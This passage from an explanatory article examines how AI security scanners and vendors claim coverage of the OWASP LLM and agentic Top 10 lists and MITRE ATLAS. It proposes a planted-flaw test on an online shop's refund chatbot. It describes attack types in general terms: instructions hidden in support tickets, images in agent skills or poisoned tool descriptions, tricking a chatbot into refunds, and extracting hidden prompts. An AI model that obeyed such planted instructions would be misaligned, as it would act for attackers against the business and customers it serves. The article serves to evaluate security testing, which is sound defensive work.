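| Training data extraction | LLM06 | Unbounded consumption |

Promptfoo can't fix its presets simply by renumbering them. Suppose the shop uses a saved configuration to run "owasp:llm:04" every week and look for signs of poisoning. If promptfoo switched that preset to the 2026 list, the same configuration would start running supply chain tests. A chart of the weekly results might then show a sudden improvement caused entirely by the change of tests. Presets with the year in their names would let old and new configurations work side by side.

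Some tools already use clearer labels. Escape's *LLM sensitive information disclosure* uses "LLM06:2023", which is out of date but still easy to look up. Giskard's page on internal information exposure had only "OWASP LLM 01-07" in its title in March 2026, but by April the page used "LLM07:2025". Akka's *Hazard reference* names the risk in each label, as in "owasp:llm04_data_and_model_poisoning", so the label is clear even without the year.

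### Changes to ATLAS

Changes to ATLAS are less disruptive because its identifiers don't depend on rank. When MITRE renamed ML Attack Staging to AI Attack Staging, the tactic kept its identifier, AML.TA0001. Promptfoo still accepts the old name in users' configurations, which is safe because no other tactic uses that name. MITRE has also renamed techniques, such as LLM Plugin Compromise, which became AI Agent Tool Invocation in autumn 2025.

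The main difficulty with ATLAS is its growth. The autumn 2025 update added techniques for stealing passwords from an AI agent's configuration, finding out which tools an agent has, and using those tools to send data out. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the Lateral Movement tactic dates from 27 October 2025 and raised the number of tactics from 15 to 16.

A tool's coverage therefore falls if its tests stay the same. For a tool that tests 33 techniques, the figures would be:

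| ATLAS release | Techniques | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 66 | 50% |
| November 2025 | 84 | 39% |
| May 2026 | 101 | 33% |

Vectra AI gives the November count and identifies that release as version 5.1.0. MITRE now numbers releases by date, so the version after the 5.x series is 2026.07. The 2026.07 file also has a separate version number for its format, 6.0.0, which a report could easily cite by mistake.

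The newer data also lists the kinds of AI system each technique applies to, such as predictive, generative or agentic. A vendor could use this to leave out techniques that don't apply to a chatbot, which would make the percentage more meaningful as long as the vendor explained in the report which techniques it left out and why.

ATLAS and ATT&CK can also change at different times. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS 2026.07 still has Defense Evasion. A company that reports against both catalogues needs to record the version of each.

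### The separate list for AI agents

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, has its own numbers, ASI01 to ASI10. AASTF (2026), a page from the makers of a testing tool for agents, gives the risks in short form:

- ASI01: Agent goal hijack
- ASI02: Tool misuse
- ASI03: Identity and privilege abuse
- ASI04: Supply chain
- ASI05: Code execution
- ASI06: Context and memory manipulation
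- ASI07: Communication between agents
- ASI08: Cascading failures
- ASI09: Exploitation of human trust
- ASI10: Rogue agents

The two lists only partly overlap. If an attacker tricks the shop's chatbot into issuing a refund, the failure could count as excessive agency on the LLM list and tool misuse on the agentic list. But a test of whether one agent trusts forged messages from another does not obviously fit any of the ten LLM risks. A vendor that claims to cover "the OWASP Top 10" could mean either list, or one of OWASP's lists for web applications and APIs.

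Tools already use different names for the same agentic labels. Dreadnode calls ASI04 "Insecure Data Handling" and ASI05 "Insecure Output Handling", while AASTF uses the published names for both. A Dreadnode result for ASI04 might therefore not cover the supply chain, even though the label itself is valid.

### What a report needs to record

For a reader to understand a result months later, the report needs at least four details:

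- The edition of the OWASP list or the release of ATLAS, with the name of each risk or technique
- The name and version of the tool
- The tests that ran, with the number of attempts and any changes to the default settings
- The date of the scan

A preset's name alone does not identify which tests were run, because a tool's makers can change what the preset includes. The tool's version also matters for reading the results. According to garak's *analyze*, its analysis programs expect a report from the same version of garak and may not work with older ones. garak also produces a checksum, a short code, for its overall score. If two scans have different checksums, they are not comparable.

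The application's version is also worth recording, because a scan of last month's chatbot may not apply to today's. Promptfoo lets users save a code version with each scan.

*Frameworks*, a file from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has fields for the version of each outside framework and the date of its last update. A scanner could copy these fields into every report.

For the shop's prompt injection tests, a complete entry might read: "Prompt injection (LLM01:2026). Lowest result from four tests: 70 of 100 attempts resisted, with instructions placed in a support ticket. Scanner version 3.2, chatbot version 18, default settings, 5 December 2026. Full test list attached." This is longer than "LLM01: fail", but another team could use it to repeat the scan and see whether the chatbot had improved.

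If an old report doesn't state which edition of the list it used, the names of the risks may reveal it. Model theft appears only in the 2023 list, system prompt leakage only in the 2025 list, and hidden context exposure only in the 2026 list. The report's date is less reliable because, although a report from before August 2026 can't use the third edition, a later one may still use the first.

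## Coverage claims in directories and marketing

Buyers usually see a claim of coverage before they see any test results. The claim may be a row of labels in a directory or a figure such as "10 / 10" on a vendor's website. It seldom comes with the list of tests, attack counts and version numbers needed to check it.

### OWASP's solutions directory

OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape* is a directory of commercial and open-source products. Each entry lists the OWASP risks the product addresses and the project stages at which a company would use it, from planning through testing to daily operation.

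OWASP takes submissions to the directory through an online form. It promises to review each one for accuracy but doesn't explain in its instructions what the reviewer checks. It does warn that it will reject entries whose descriptions mention competing products. OWASP describes the directory as a community resource and says it is neither a comprehensive list nor an endorsement.

In a copy from May 2026, every OWASP label ended in ":23", for the 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition was then current. All ten labels appeared together in 22 places. The directory repeats an entry under several stages, however, and without the repeats only nine entries had all ten:

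| Entry with all ten risks | Times shown | Stages include testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Noma Security | 7 | Yes |
| Securiti | 5 | No |
| Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit | 3 | Yes |
| Aqua Security | 2 | Yes |
| Adversa AI Red Teaming Platform | 1 | Yes, and no other stage |
| StrideGPT | 1 | No, planning only |
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | No, planning only |
| Lakera | 1 | No, monitoring only |
| Cranium | 1 | No, governance only |

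Five of the nine entries don't include testing among their stages. If a buyer looking for a scanner searched for products with all ten labels, more than half of the results would be other kinds of products.

The directory labels ATLAS with all ten OWASP risks, although ATLAS is a catalogue and sends no attacks. OWASP lists it as a tool for planning tests, but a team can plan a test for a risk and never run it. Garak has more than 190 probes, and its developers have tagged them with several OWASP risks, but the directory labels it only with prompt injection. A coverage figure based on these labels would be 100% for ATLAS and 10% for garak.

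OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2 2026* (2026) summarizes the same market. OWASP calls the sheet a "peer-reviewed resource", and it is meant to identify each product's coverage of security tasks and "Top 10 threat mitigation". Mitigation means reducing a risk, so under this wording a filter, a planning aid and a scanner can all earn the same label.

The directory also contains mistakes that the review for accuracy missed. It misspells Fickling, the scanner for pickle files, as "Flickling" and labels it LLM03:23, the code for training data poisoning. Fickling looks for malicious code in files, which the 2023 edition put under supply chain, LLM05. The number would be correct for the 2025 edition, in which supply chain is LLM03.

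### The expanded directory

In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced an expanded directory with separate views for generative AI, AI agents and red teaming (simulated attacks). The announcement also presented the 2026 edition of the LLM list. A copy of the expanded directory, OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, shows 21 entries, 14 for LLM products and seven for agents.

Of the 14 LLM entries, five use 2023 labels, six use 2025 labels, one uses both and two have no labels. None uses a label from the 2026 edition. Three entries are labeled with all ten risks: Apex Security AI, NeuralTrust's application firewall and a platform from ForceAI Security for running AI agents in a company's security department. OWASP doesn't list any of these three under testing. It lists promptfoo there with only one label, prompt injection, although promptfoo has a preset for each of the ten risks.

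ForceAI also has a monitoring product that appears twice, with nearly identical descriptions. One entry lists six risks as covered and the other lists five. Only three appear in both, so the two entries together list eight different risks.

The labels for SAIFE X RedTeam, a testing product from Eroun&Company, changed in a more worrying way.

The product's May entry listed numbers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10 with the 2023 suffix, and the later copy lists the same numbers with the 2025 suffix. Four of those numbers refer to different risks in the two editions. Number 10, for example, changed from model theft to unbounded consumption, so the product's listed coverage changed with no sign that the product had. Either the May entry had the wrong year, or somebody updated the year without checking the numbers.

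All seven entries for AI agents omit ASI04, the supply chain risk on OWASP's agentic list. One of them is for NeuralTrust's Model Scanner, which inspects model files for unsafe code and verifies that nobody has altered them. Supply chain is the risk that best fits this description, but the entry lists only the other nine, including rogue agents and the exploitation of human trust, which a file scan could hardly detect. The seven entries come from five vendors, which are unlikely to have all omitted the same risk by choice, so the form or the website probably has a fault.

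### PromptArmor's ten out of ten

Vendors have more room on their own websites to explain what they mean. PromptArmor's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* advertises "10 / 10 OWASP categories covered". PromptArmor assesses the AI in products its customers buy from other companies, so if the online shop rented its chatbot, PromptArmor could report on the supplier.

The page has a short description of the work for each risk, and only the one for system prompt leakage mentions testing. For most of the others, PromptArmor examines or documents what the supplier does:

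- For sensitive information disclosure, it assesses the supplier's data-handling policies and its controls on output.
- For data and model poisoning, it flags suppliers that train on users' data by default.
- For misinformation, it documents how the supplier grounds answers in sources and signals uncertainty.
- For unbounded consumption, it assesses rate limits, quotas and related policies.

This information is useful, and a prompt scanner couldn't collect some of it. The shop couldn't learn where a supplier's model came from by chatting with it, for example. But a finding about poisoning would mean only that the supplier trains on users' conversations, which gives attackers a way to poison the model. It wouldn't show whether anyone had done so. Similarly, a written policy on rate limits doesn't prove that the limits work.

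PromptArmor also reports that it has assessed more than 10,000 vendors. With ten categories each, that makes over 100,000 assessments to keep up to date, which it could more plausibly do by reviewing documents than by hands-on attacks. The page supports the claim that every report has a section on each of the ten risks, but not that PromptArmor would detect the flaws, which a buyer might take "covered" to mean.

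### Trend Micro's nine out of ten

In *Securing the Future*, a white paper from the security company Trend Micro, Cardoso, McDuff and colleagues (2025) claim that the company's platform addresses nine of the ten risks in the 2025 OWASP list. They say the company is still developing its answer to the tenth, misinformation.

Their summary and conclusion each list only seven risks, leaving out data and model poisoning and system prompt leakage. Those two risks have their own sections later in the paper, which is an updated version, so the authors probably added the sections and forgot to update the lists. The seven risks also help explain Trend Micro's entry in the May directory. Its seven labels had the 2023 suffix, but their numbers match the seven risks exactly under the 2025 numbering, so this looks like another entry with the wrong year.

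The paper describes a whole suite of products, and the kind of protection differs from risk to risk:

| Risk (2025 edition) | Main measures in the white paper | Simulated attacks on the application? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attack simulations, filters, access controls | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Scans for known software flaws, an inventory of components, monitoring | Planned |
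| Supply chain | An inventory, scans of software and container images | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Attack simulations, malware scans, alerts when files change | Yes |
| Improper output handling | Attack simulations, filters | Yes |
| Excessive agency | Access controls, logs, checks of permissions | No |
| System prompt leakage | Attack simulations, filters, searches for passwords in code | Yes |
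| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Software updates, inspection of queries and responses | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Rate limits | No |

Simulated attacks appear under four of the nine entries. The entry for sensitive information is unclear, because the paper lists full red teaming for that risk under "future development" but says elsewhere that the existing scanner finds data leaks.

A risk without simulated attacks may still be covered, because permission checks and software inventories can reveal excessive agency and supply chain flaws that prompts would miss. The malware scans listed under poisoning provide weaker coverage, since a false refund record in the training data contains no malicious code for them to detect.

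Filtering can be mistaken for testing. For unbounded consumption, for example, the only measure is a rate limit in a product called AI Secure Access. If the shop's auditor asks whether anyone has tested the chatbot for runaway costs, the shop can truthfully reply that its security platform addresses the risk, even though nobody has sent the chatbot an expensive request to see what happens.

The rate limit may not apply to the shop's customers. Cardoso and colleagues describe AI Secure Access mainly as a way to control how employees use services such as ChatGPT. A company installs it on its users' devices or routes its own network traffic through it. A stranger who opens the shop's chat page from home has no such software, so the limit would probably restrict the shop's staff but not an attacker.

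The paper's wording is more careful than PromptArmor's. "Addresses" fairly describes a mixture of filters, scans and access controls, and the authors never claim to test for all nine risks. The weak point is the total, which counts a rate limit for one risk the same as a full set of scans and simulated attacks for another.

### Sunglasses' seven out of ten

Sunglasses, the pattern-matching scanner, is advertised with the promise "No fake coverage claims". Of these vendors' pages, its *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* comes closest to keeping such a promise. It marks each risk as covered, partial or a gap, and defines the terms. "Covered" means that the scanner produces named findings for the risk, and "partial" means that it catches some types of attack but not all.

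The headline for Sunglasses is "7 / 10", but the list below it, which uses the makers' own definitions, marks six risks as covered, one as partial and three as gaps. The partial one is data and model poisoning. Sunglasses can recognise attempts to corrupt the memory of a running agent, but its makers say that poisoned training data is outside its scope.

They also give a reason for each gap. For instance, they call misinformation "a model-behavior problem, not a pattern-match problem". Their referrals to other companies' products are probably the most useful advice on the page for a buyer. A vendor couldn't include these referrals in an OWASP directory description, which isn't allowed to mention competitors.

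Even so, a reader could easily overestimate how many detection patterns support the seven. The page displays 856 patterns next to the score, but that is the total for all 55 of the scanner's categories. By the page's own count, only 28 of those categories map to the OWASP list, although the lists under each risk name 32 different ones. The two categories listed under system prompt leakage also appear under sensitive information disclosure, so system prompt leakage adds a seventh covered or partly covered risk without adding any patterns.

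The meaning of "covered" also depends on what counts as a finding. Sunglasses searches text for signs of an attack. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot for its hidden instructions, the scanner can flag the request, but the flag doesn't show whether the chatbot would have complied. For excessive agency, it looks for attempts to gain extra privileges, so a chatbot that already has more privileges than it needs would produce no finding until somebody tried to exploit them. The page therefore supports a claim that Sunglasses recognises attacks related to these risks, which is different from finding the flaws in an application.

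### How a listing comes to look like approval

Vendors don't always repeat the directory's disclaimer when they promote it. Mindgard's *Analyst Report* (2025), on the company's website, presents OWASP's landscape as an "industry report" that maps out "key vendors and solutions". Mindgard's own testing product has seven labels in the May directory. In the technology business, an analyst report usually gives a research firm's comparison and opinion of products. OWASP accepts open submissions and offers no opinion, but a buyer who reads Mindgard's description could take inclusion as a mark of quality.

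A second directory listing can repeat a coverage claim without adding evidence for it. Adversa, which has all ten labels from OWASP, also appears in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The entry, OECD's *Adversa*, describes an audit that covers "hundreds of known LLM vulnerabilities" as well as the OWASP list, but it doesn't name the tests for any risk.

The entry also calls Adversa's platform "innovative" and its attack simulation "state-of-the-art", which suggests that the company wrote the text. The OECD states below the entry that neither it nor its members have vetted or endorsed the tools in the catalogue. If Adversa supplied both entries, a buyer who finds the company in two respected places still has information from only one source.

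Some companies in OWASP's directory also help pay for the project. OWASP (2026) named F5, NeuralTrust and Straiker among its new sponsors in March, and all three have products in the directory. It listed Lakera, one of the nine with all ten labels in May, as a former sponsor. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* mentions that the company is a Gold Sponsor.

Sponsors don't seem to get extra labels. In May, F5's gateway had only four and Straiker's product had six. The labels for garak and ATLAS show that the number follows no consistent rule for anyone. But a sponsor can truthfully advertise that it supports OWASP and that OWASP lists its product, and a buyer may infer from those two facts that OWASP has approved the product, which it has never done.

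### OWASP's position on full coverage

OWASP's clearest statement about such claims concerns its older list for web applications. In *How to use the OWASP Top 10 as a standard*, part of the 2021 edition, OWASP "discourages any claims of full coverage" and says that tools cannot comprehensively "detect, test, or protect against" the ten risks. The wording applies to filters that block attacks as well as scanners that look for flaws.

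One of OWASP's examples is a company's ability to notice an attack through its logs. A code analysis tool can find places where nothing is logged, but it may not be able to tell whether the important security events are being logged. An assessor has to interview staff and review how they handled past incidents to find out whether anyone would act on the logs. OWASP calls the list the "bare minimum" for penetration testing and for tools.

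The web list has since had a 2025 edition. According to NVISO, OWASP now makes clear that the list is mainly for raising awareness and no longer claims that it is a testable standard. NVISO adds that half of the ten categories now contain more than 30 types of weakness each, as listed in the public CWE catalogue. A tool that tests for one of 31 types covers about 3% of the types in that category, but it can still show a tick beside the category's name.

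The developers of ZAP, an open-source web scanner, similarly warn that any fully automated tool claiming to protect against the whole OWASP Top 10 for web applications is being "economical with the truth". Their guide to the 2021 list includes components that can help with all ten risks, but it marks the ones that a person has to operate, such as a proxy for intercepting and changing requests.

OWASP's statement doesn't mention the LLM list, and the GenAI project's directory publishes entries labeled with all ten LLM risks. The statement and the directory are consistent if a label means only that a product is relevant to a risk. But the directory has no way to mark partial coverage, so an entry with all ten labels closely resembles the claim that OWASP discourages elsewhere.

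The OWASP Foundation has some control over how companies use the OWASP name and logo because they are its registered trademarks. Referring to the list to explain what a product does is different from implying that OWASP has approved the product.

Regulators can also act against exaggerated claims about automated tools. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission issued an order against accessiBe, which had claimed that its automated tool made websites meet an accessibility standard. That standard has written requirements that a website can be checked against. The OWASP LLM Top 10 has no such requirements, so a claim to cover all ten categories would probably be harder to disprove. A vendor could say it meant only that it had a test, or a section in a report, for each category.

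### The vendors' side

Vendors publish these tables partly because buyers ask for them. Invicti's *An automated scanner that finds all OWASP Top 10 security flaws?* reports that people often ask whether the company's web scanner can find everything on the web list. Invicti answers that no automated tool can, but it thinks a plain "no" is not enough and explains why.

A table also saves both parties work. Sunglasses' makers say framework mappings let buyers and auditors see what the product catches without learning its internal categories. They invite readers to report incorrect mappings.

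*A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) describes overlapping product categories, products named after what their makers hope to achieve, and demonstrations that could support several different sales pitches. Buyers can't find what they need, and sellers struggle to explain what they offer. In such a market, a vendor that admits its product covers only four risks may lose sales to one that claims ten for a similar product, even if the first product is better at finding flaws.

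Directories make it even harder to report coverage honestly. An entry in OWASP's directory has room for a short description and a row of labels, and each label is either present or absent. Sunglasses detects only part of the poisoning risk, but its makers could not mark that label as partial. They would have to claim the whole risk or give up credit for the part the tool detects.

Zeltser and Sounil Yu have built a catalogue that classifies products in more detail. It places each product in a grid of 48 cells, which pair eight types of AI asset with six security functions from a US government framework. The framework separates protecting a system from detecting attacks on it, so a filter would go in a different cell from a product that only raises alerts. Someone still has to place each product correctly, and a filled cell doesn't show how well the product works.

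Lack of space is a weaker excuse on a vendor's own website. Detectify's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 2025 for Modern Application Security* addresses the web scanner's gap in logging coverage in one sentence, telling customers they also need an internal audit. PromptArmor already has a sentence or two for each risk, so it could replace "covered" with "tested" or "documented" without using more space. Trend Micro's white paper has more than 20 pages, enough for a table showing which of its nine risks the company tests for and which it only filters.

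## How to check a coverage claim

A buyer can measure a tool's detection rate by planting known flaws in a copy of the application and counting how many the tool finds. The same test can show how often the tool reports a flaw that isn't there.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a test of this kind. MCP servers are programs that give AI agents access to tools and data. The researchers generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack, and ran two open-source scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, detected only four of the 120, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did much better overall, but it detected all ten servers for some types of attack and none for others. A single total would hide such gaps, so a buyer needs to test the tool on several flaws for each risk and get a separate result for each risk.

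That test included no harmless servers, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) shows why a test also needs a clean copy of each attacked item. It tested five scanners on skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an AI agent can load. The researchers hid hostile instructions in images in 36 of the packages. No scanner flagged more than four of the 36, and even those detections were doubtful because the scanners raised largely the same alerts on the clean versions.

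### Planting the flaws

For the online shop's refund chatbot, the test would have seven steps:

1. Copy the application, using invented customers and a dummy payment system.
2. Plant several flaws for each risk and give each flaw a switch, so that the team can turn on one at a time. One flaw could be a refund tool that pays out any amount.
3. Build a safe counterpart for each flaw. For the refund tool, this could be a version that accepts the same request but sends anything above £100 to an employee for approval.
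4. Exploit each flaw by hand to confirm that it works, and try the same attack on the safe version.
5. Write down what counts as finding each flaw. In the test of MCP servers, the scanner had to identify the attack itself, and reports of unrelated problems didn't count.
6. Run the tool several times on every version, with the settings the shop would normally use.
7. Compare the tool's reports with the list, and record the flaws found, the flaws missed and the false alarms for each risk.

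The fourth step is especially important with language models, because their behaviour varies. If a planted instruction in a support ticket works only once in 20 attempts, even a good scanner could easily miss it.

The vendor shouldn't see the list of flaws in advance. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents find and repair flaws in code, published 100 of its 250 tasks and kept the rest private. The agents get a description of the system, but no hint about the type, location or number of flaws. The shop could similarly give the vendor a few sample flaws to practise on and keep the rest secret.

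The number of runs also affects the result. The best agent in *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 67% of tasks with one attempt and 79% with four. More runs also produce more false alarms, but counting only reports that appear in at least two of three runs reduces them. If a scanner has a 30% chance of flagging a safe version in each run, this rule lowers the chance of a false alarm across three runs from 66% to 22%.

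AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and $0.50 to scan each server. At that rate, scanning 50 versions three times each would take about 25 hours and cost about $75. The shop would probably spend much more on building and checking the flaws.

### The OWASP Benchmark

The model for this test is the OWASP Benchmark, which measures tools that look for flaws in web applications. OWASP first released it in 2015. Version 1.2 is a working Java application with 2,740 test cases in 11 categories, such as SQL injection and weak cryptography. Each case contains either one real flaw or one fake flaw, which is code that might look dangerous but is safe.

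The Benchmark scores a tool separately for each category:

Score = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the detection rate, and the false positive rate is the share of fake flaws that the tool reports. A tool that reports 98% of the real flaws and 5% of the fake ones scores 93, the difference between the two rates. A tool that flags everything finds every real flaw but scores zero. A tool that flips a coin also scores zero on average. Statisticians call this measure the Youden index. The overall score is the average of the category scores, so the 35 test cases for XPath injection count as much as the 504 for SQL injection.

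Vendors' own results are high. Fluid Attacks' *OWASP Benchmark results* advertises a perfect score of 100. Kiuwan's *DIY Guide to the OWASP Benchmark* reports that in April 2020 the company's tool found all the real flaws and flagged 16.7% of the fake ones, for a score of 83. ZAP, which publishes its results case by case, judged 224 of the 251 command injection cases correctly and reports that share, 89%, as its score. The Benchmark's formula would give a score of about 78 if half of the 251 cases are fake.

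OWASP has tested commercial tools but has not published their results by name, because many licences forbid it. The shop should therefore read its contract before sharing its own test results.

Some vendors dispute what OWASP counts as a flaw. Checkmarx objects that its tool loses points for reporting vulnerable code that can never run, because it thinks developers should fix that code anyway. Sonar's *Takeaways from building a SAST product* excludes 372 of the 1,572 injection cases, or 24%, and reports a score of 84 on the rest. One of Sonar's objections is that many cases label code dangerous for merely referring to a file, when the harm comes from reading or writing it. That objection is reasonable, but a vendor can also improve its own score by choosing which cases to count. The shop's test would leave less to argue about, because someone would have exploited every flaw by hand.

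A more serious criticism is that a high score may not mean good performance on real applications. OWASP acknowledges that most of its test cases are much simpler than real code, and it publishes the correct answer to every one. *RealVuln* (2026) cites a benchmark from Fluid Attacks in which the best fully automated tool found 22.7% of the known flaws. AI-based tools may also have seen the answers in their training data. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples than on others.

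Even a perfect score on the OWASP Benchmark would not justify a claim that a tool covers the whole OWASP Top 10 for web applications. The Benchmark tests only 11 kinds of flaw, and OWASP lists "all vulnerability types in the OWASP Top 10" as a possible future addition.

### The test on the refund chatbot

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop plants five flaws for each of five risks and builds a safe counterpart for each flaw, making 25 flawed versions and 25 safe ones. The scanner sends chat messages and submits support tickets. The shop runs it three times on each version and counts only reports that appear in at least two runs.

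| Risk (2026 edition) | Flaws found | Flaws missed | False alarms on five safe versions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Excessive agency | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| Hidden context exposure | 5 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 7 | 32 |

The scanner found every hidden context exposure flaw, but it scored only 20 in that category because it also flagged four of the five safe versions. In the safe versions, the chatbot answers requests for its instructions with harmless made-up text, so the scanner probably flags almost any reply that looks like instructions.

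For excessive agency, the scanner flagged one flawed version and one safe version, so its reports are no better than guesses. It flagged the safe version, a refund tool with proper limits, only because the tool could issue refunds. Real scanners make similar mistakes. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that one scanner often treated harmless abilities, such as file access, as evidence of an attack.

The scanner's logs can help explain the misses. The shop had planted two prompt injection flaws in the chat window and one each in the support tickets, the returns policy and the output of the refund tool. The scanner missed the flaws in the returns policy and the tool output because it never sent an attack through either. For excessive agency, it sent attacks that produced improper refunds but missed them because its detector read only the chatbot's replies. The vendor would have to add entry points to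 fix the prompt injection tests, and give the detector access to refund records to fix the excessive agency tests.

The scanner may also report a problem that isn't on the shop's list. Someone has to check it by hand before calling it a false alarm, because the copy may contain real flaws that nobody knew about.

### How uncertain the results are

With only five flaws per risk, chance has a large effect on the results. The Wilson interval is a common way to estimate the range. If the tool finds a share *p* of *n* flaws, the 95% interval is:

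(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The shop's scanner found four of the five flaws in sensitive information disclosure, or 80%, and flagged one of the five safe versions, for a score of 60. This table shows how uncertain those figures are, and how uncertain they would be with more flaws and the same percentages:

| Flaws planted, with as many safe versions | 95% interval for the share found | 95% interval for the score |
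|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38–96% | 0–83 |
| 10 | 49–94% | 16–80 |
| 20 | 58–92% | 29–77 |
| 50 | 67–89% | 42–72 |

The shop can't be confident that the scanner does better than guessing even on its highest-scoring risk. The total is more reliable, because 15 out of 25 gives an interval of 41% to 77%. Repeating the scans would not narrow these intervals much, since 75 scans of the flawed versions still test only 25 flaws.

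A test with only five flaws can still refute a strong claim. If the scanner found 90% of excessive agency flaws, it would find at most one of the five only about once in 2,000 tests.

Comparing two scanners requires similar care. Suppose a second scanner finds ten of the 25 flaws, including two that the first missed, but misses seven that the first found. If the scanners were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time, so the shop would have only weak evidence that the first scanner is better.

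These calculations also depend on the planted flaws being a fair sample of real ones, which they probably aren't. Engineers tend to plant flaws they already know about, so adding some from past incidents and earlier penetration tests would make the sample more representative.

A buyer who can't plant flaws can check a sample of the tool's findings instead. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) did this for a scanner of MCP servers. One person judged 294 findings, 42 of each type, in shuffled order and by written rules, and 56% were real (95% interval 50% to 62%). The share was 79% to 93% for types that depend on a simple pattern in the code, but 17% to 24% for types that depend on how the program later uses a value. The same person inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, to estimate what it had missed.

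### Existing tests and practice applications

No public equivalent of the OWASP Benchmark seems to exist yet for the OWASP LLM Top 10. OWASP's AI Red Teaming & Evaluation initiative would be the most likely to publish one, and OWASP promises benchmarks on the initiative's page. In November 2026, however, the only publications listed there were guides, a manual, criteria for choosing vendors and a product directory.

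*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) uses 100 attack prompts, ten for each risk, to grade how well ten versions of Meta's Llama models identify and neutralise attacks. This doesn't show whether a scanner would find a flaw, because the benchmark doesn't include a flawed application to scan.

The nearest equivalents are tests of scanners for agent skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner detected 2.5% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones, which would give it a score of 1 under the Benchmark's formula. SkillFortify detected 25.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 49.9% of the harmless ones. Its score would be −25, so reversing all its verdicts would have improved it.

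Cisco's scanner detected far more in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), catching 73 of 80 malicious skills. But it also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones, so its score would be 36. The two tests used different skills and settings, and the scanner detected almost nothing in one and almost everything in the other. A product's published score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the product on your own application.

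A buyer that can't copy its own application could start with a deliberately vulnerable one. FinBot, an AI agent in a simulated financial services application, is probably the closest to the refund chatbot. It went live in April 2026, according to OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026). Modalavalasa's *OWASP FinBot CTF* lists its weaknesses as indirect prompts, unsafe tool use, broken authorisation and weak controls while the agent is running.

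SECFORCE's *LLMGoat* has ten challenges, one for each risk on the OWASP LLM list. It quickly exposes tests that do nothing, but with one flaw per risk, a scanner can score only 0% or 100% on each. OWASP's *Basileak* is a vulnerable language model for practising prompt injection, with twelve categories of attack. OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab* has test environments that developers can adapt, so it may be the best starting point for a buyer who wants to plant more flaws.

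All four are public, so a vendor can tune its scanner to them. They are also mainly for training people, so the buyer would probably have to add safe versions to measure false alarms.

### OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor

A planted-flaw test takes work, and a buyer may want to narrow down the list of vendors first. On 4 February 2026, OWASP (2026) published its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, a guide to telling meaningful tests from superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) explains that many buyers struggle to make this distinction. Its account of the guide includes these warning signs:

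- The vendor presents a stock collection of jailbreaks as original work.
- It makes vague claims of one-click testing or complete coverage.
- It tests only what the model writes, and not the tools it calls or the actions it takes.
- It gives scores without explaining how it calculates severity or how someone else could reproduce the results.

The warning about complete coverage echoes OWASP's older one about its web list.

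According to a Help Net Security guide, better vendors can show repeatable tests that use whole conversations, custom attacks that have produced new findings, and human checks of serious results. The guide also favours logs that let a buyer replay an attack step by step. The shop would need such logs to find out why the scanner missed a flaw.

The guide calls for different metrics for each type of application. For chatbots, these include the jailbreak success rate, how often attacks get past filters, how often the model invents answers, and how serious any leaks are. Applications that search documents also need a measure of how reliable the search is under attack. For agents, the guide adds the rate of unsafe tool calls and how often one agent corrupts another.

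Most of these metrics describe the application being tested, not the tool, so a vendor could supply all of them while using a detector that misses half of the successful attacks. The planted-flaw test evaluates the tool itself.

usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), an article by a German security testing firm, calls the guide solid but criticises its division of applications into simple and advanced. Chatbots count as simple, although some of them handle sensitive data or trigger real actions. The refund chatbot is a good example, because it answers questions like a simple system and moves money like an advanced one. usd also thinks that the guide gives automated tools too much prominence. It sells tests by human experts, so it has an interest in that argument, but its point about chatbots holds regardless.

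### A model coverage statement

The shop tested five of the ten OWASP risks, and its report also needs to cover the other five: supply chain, data and model poisoning, misinformation, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Under OWASP AI Exchange's rule that "coverage gaps are findings", the report would list each of these as an untested risk, which somebody then has to test or accept.

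The rule also applies within a single risk. For applications that search documents, the Exchange says an untested route into the document collection is "a finding, not an assumption of safety". The returns policy would therefore be a finding in the scanner's report, even if nobody knew of a flaw there. For agents, the Exchange asks testers to state how deeply they tested each of four layers: the model's reasoning, tool use, infrastructure and communication between agents.

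The Exchange also recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live application. It recommends including ordinary, harmless requests to check that the defences don't block too many real customers.

A complete statement for one risk might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Risk and edition | Prompt injection (LLM01:2026) |
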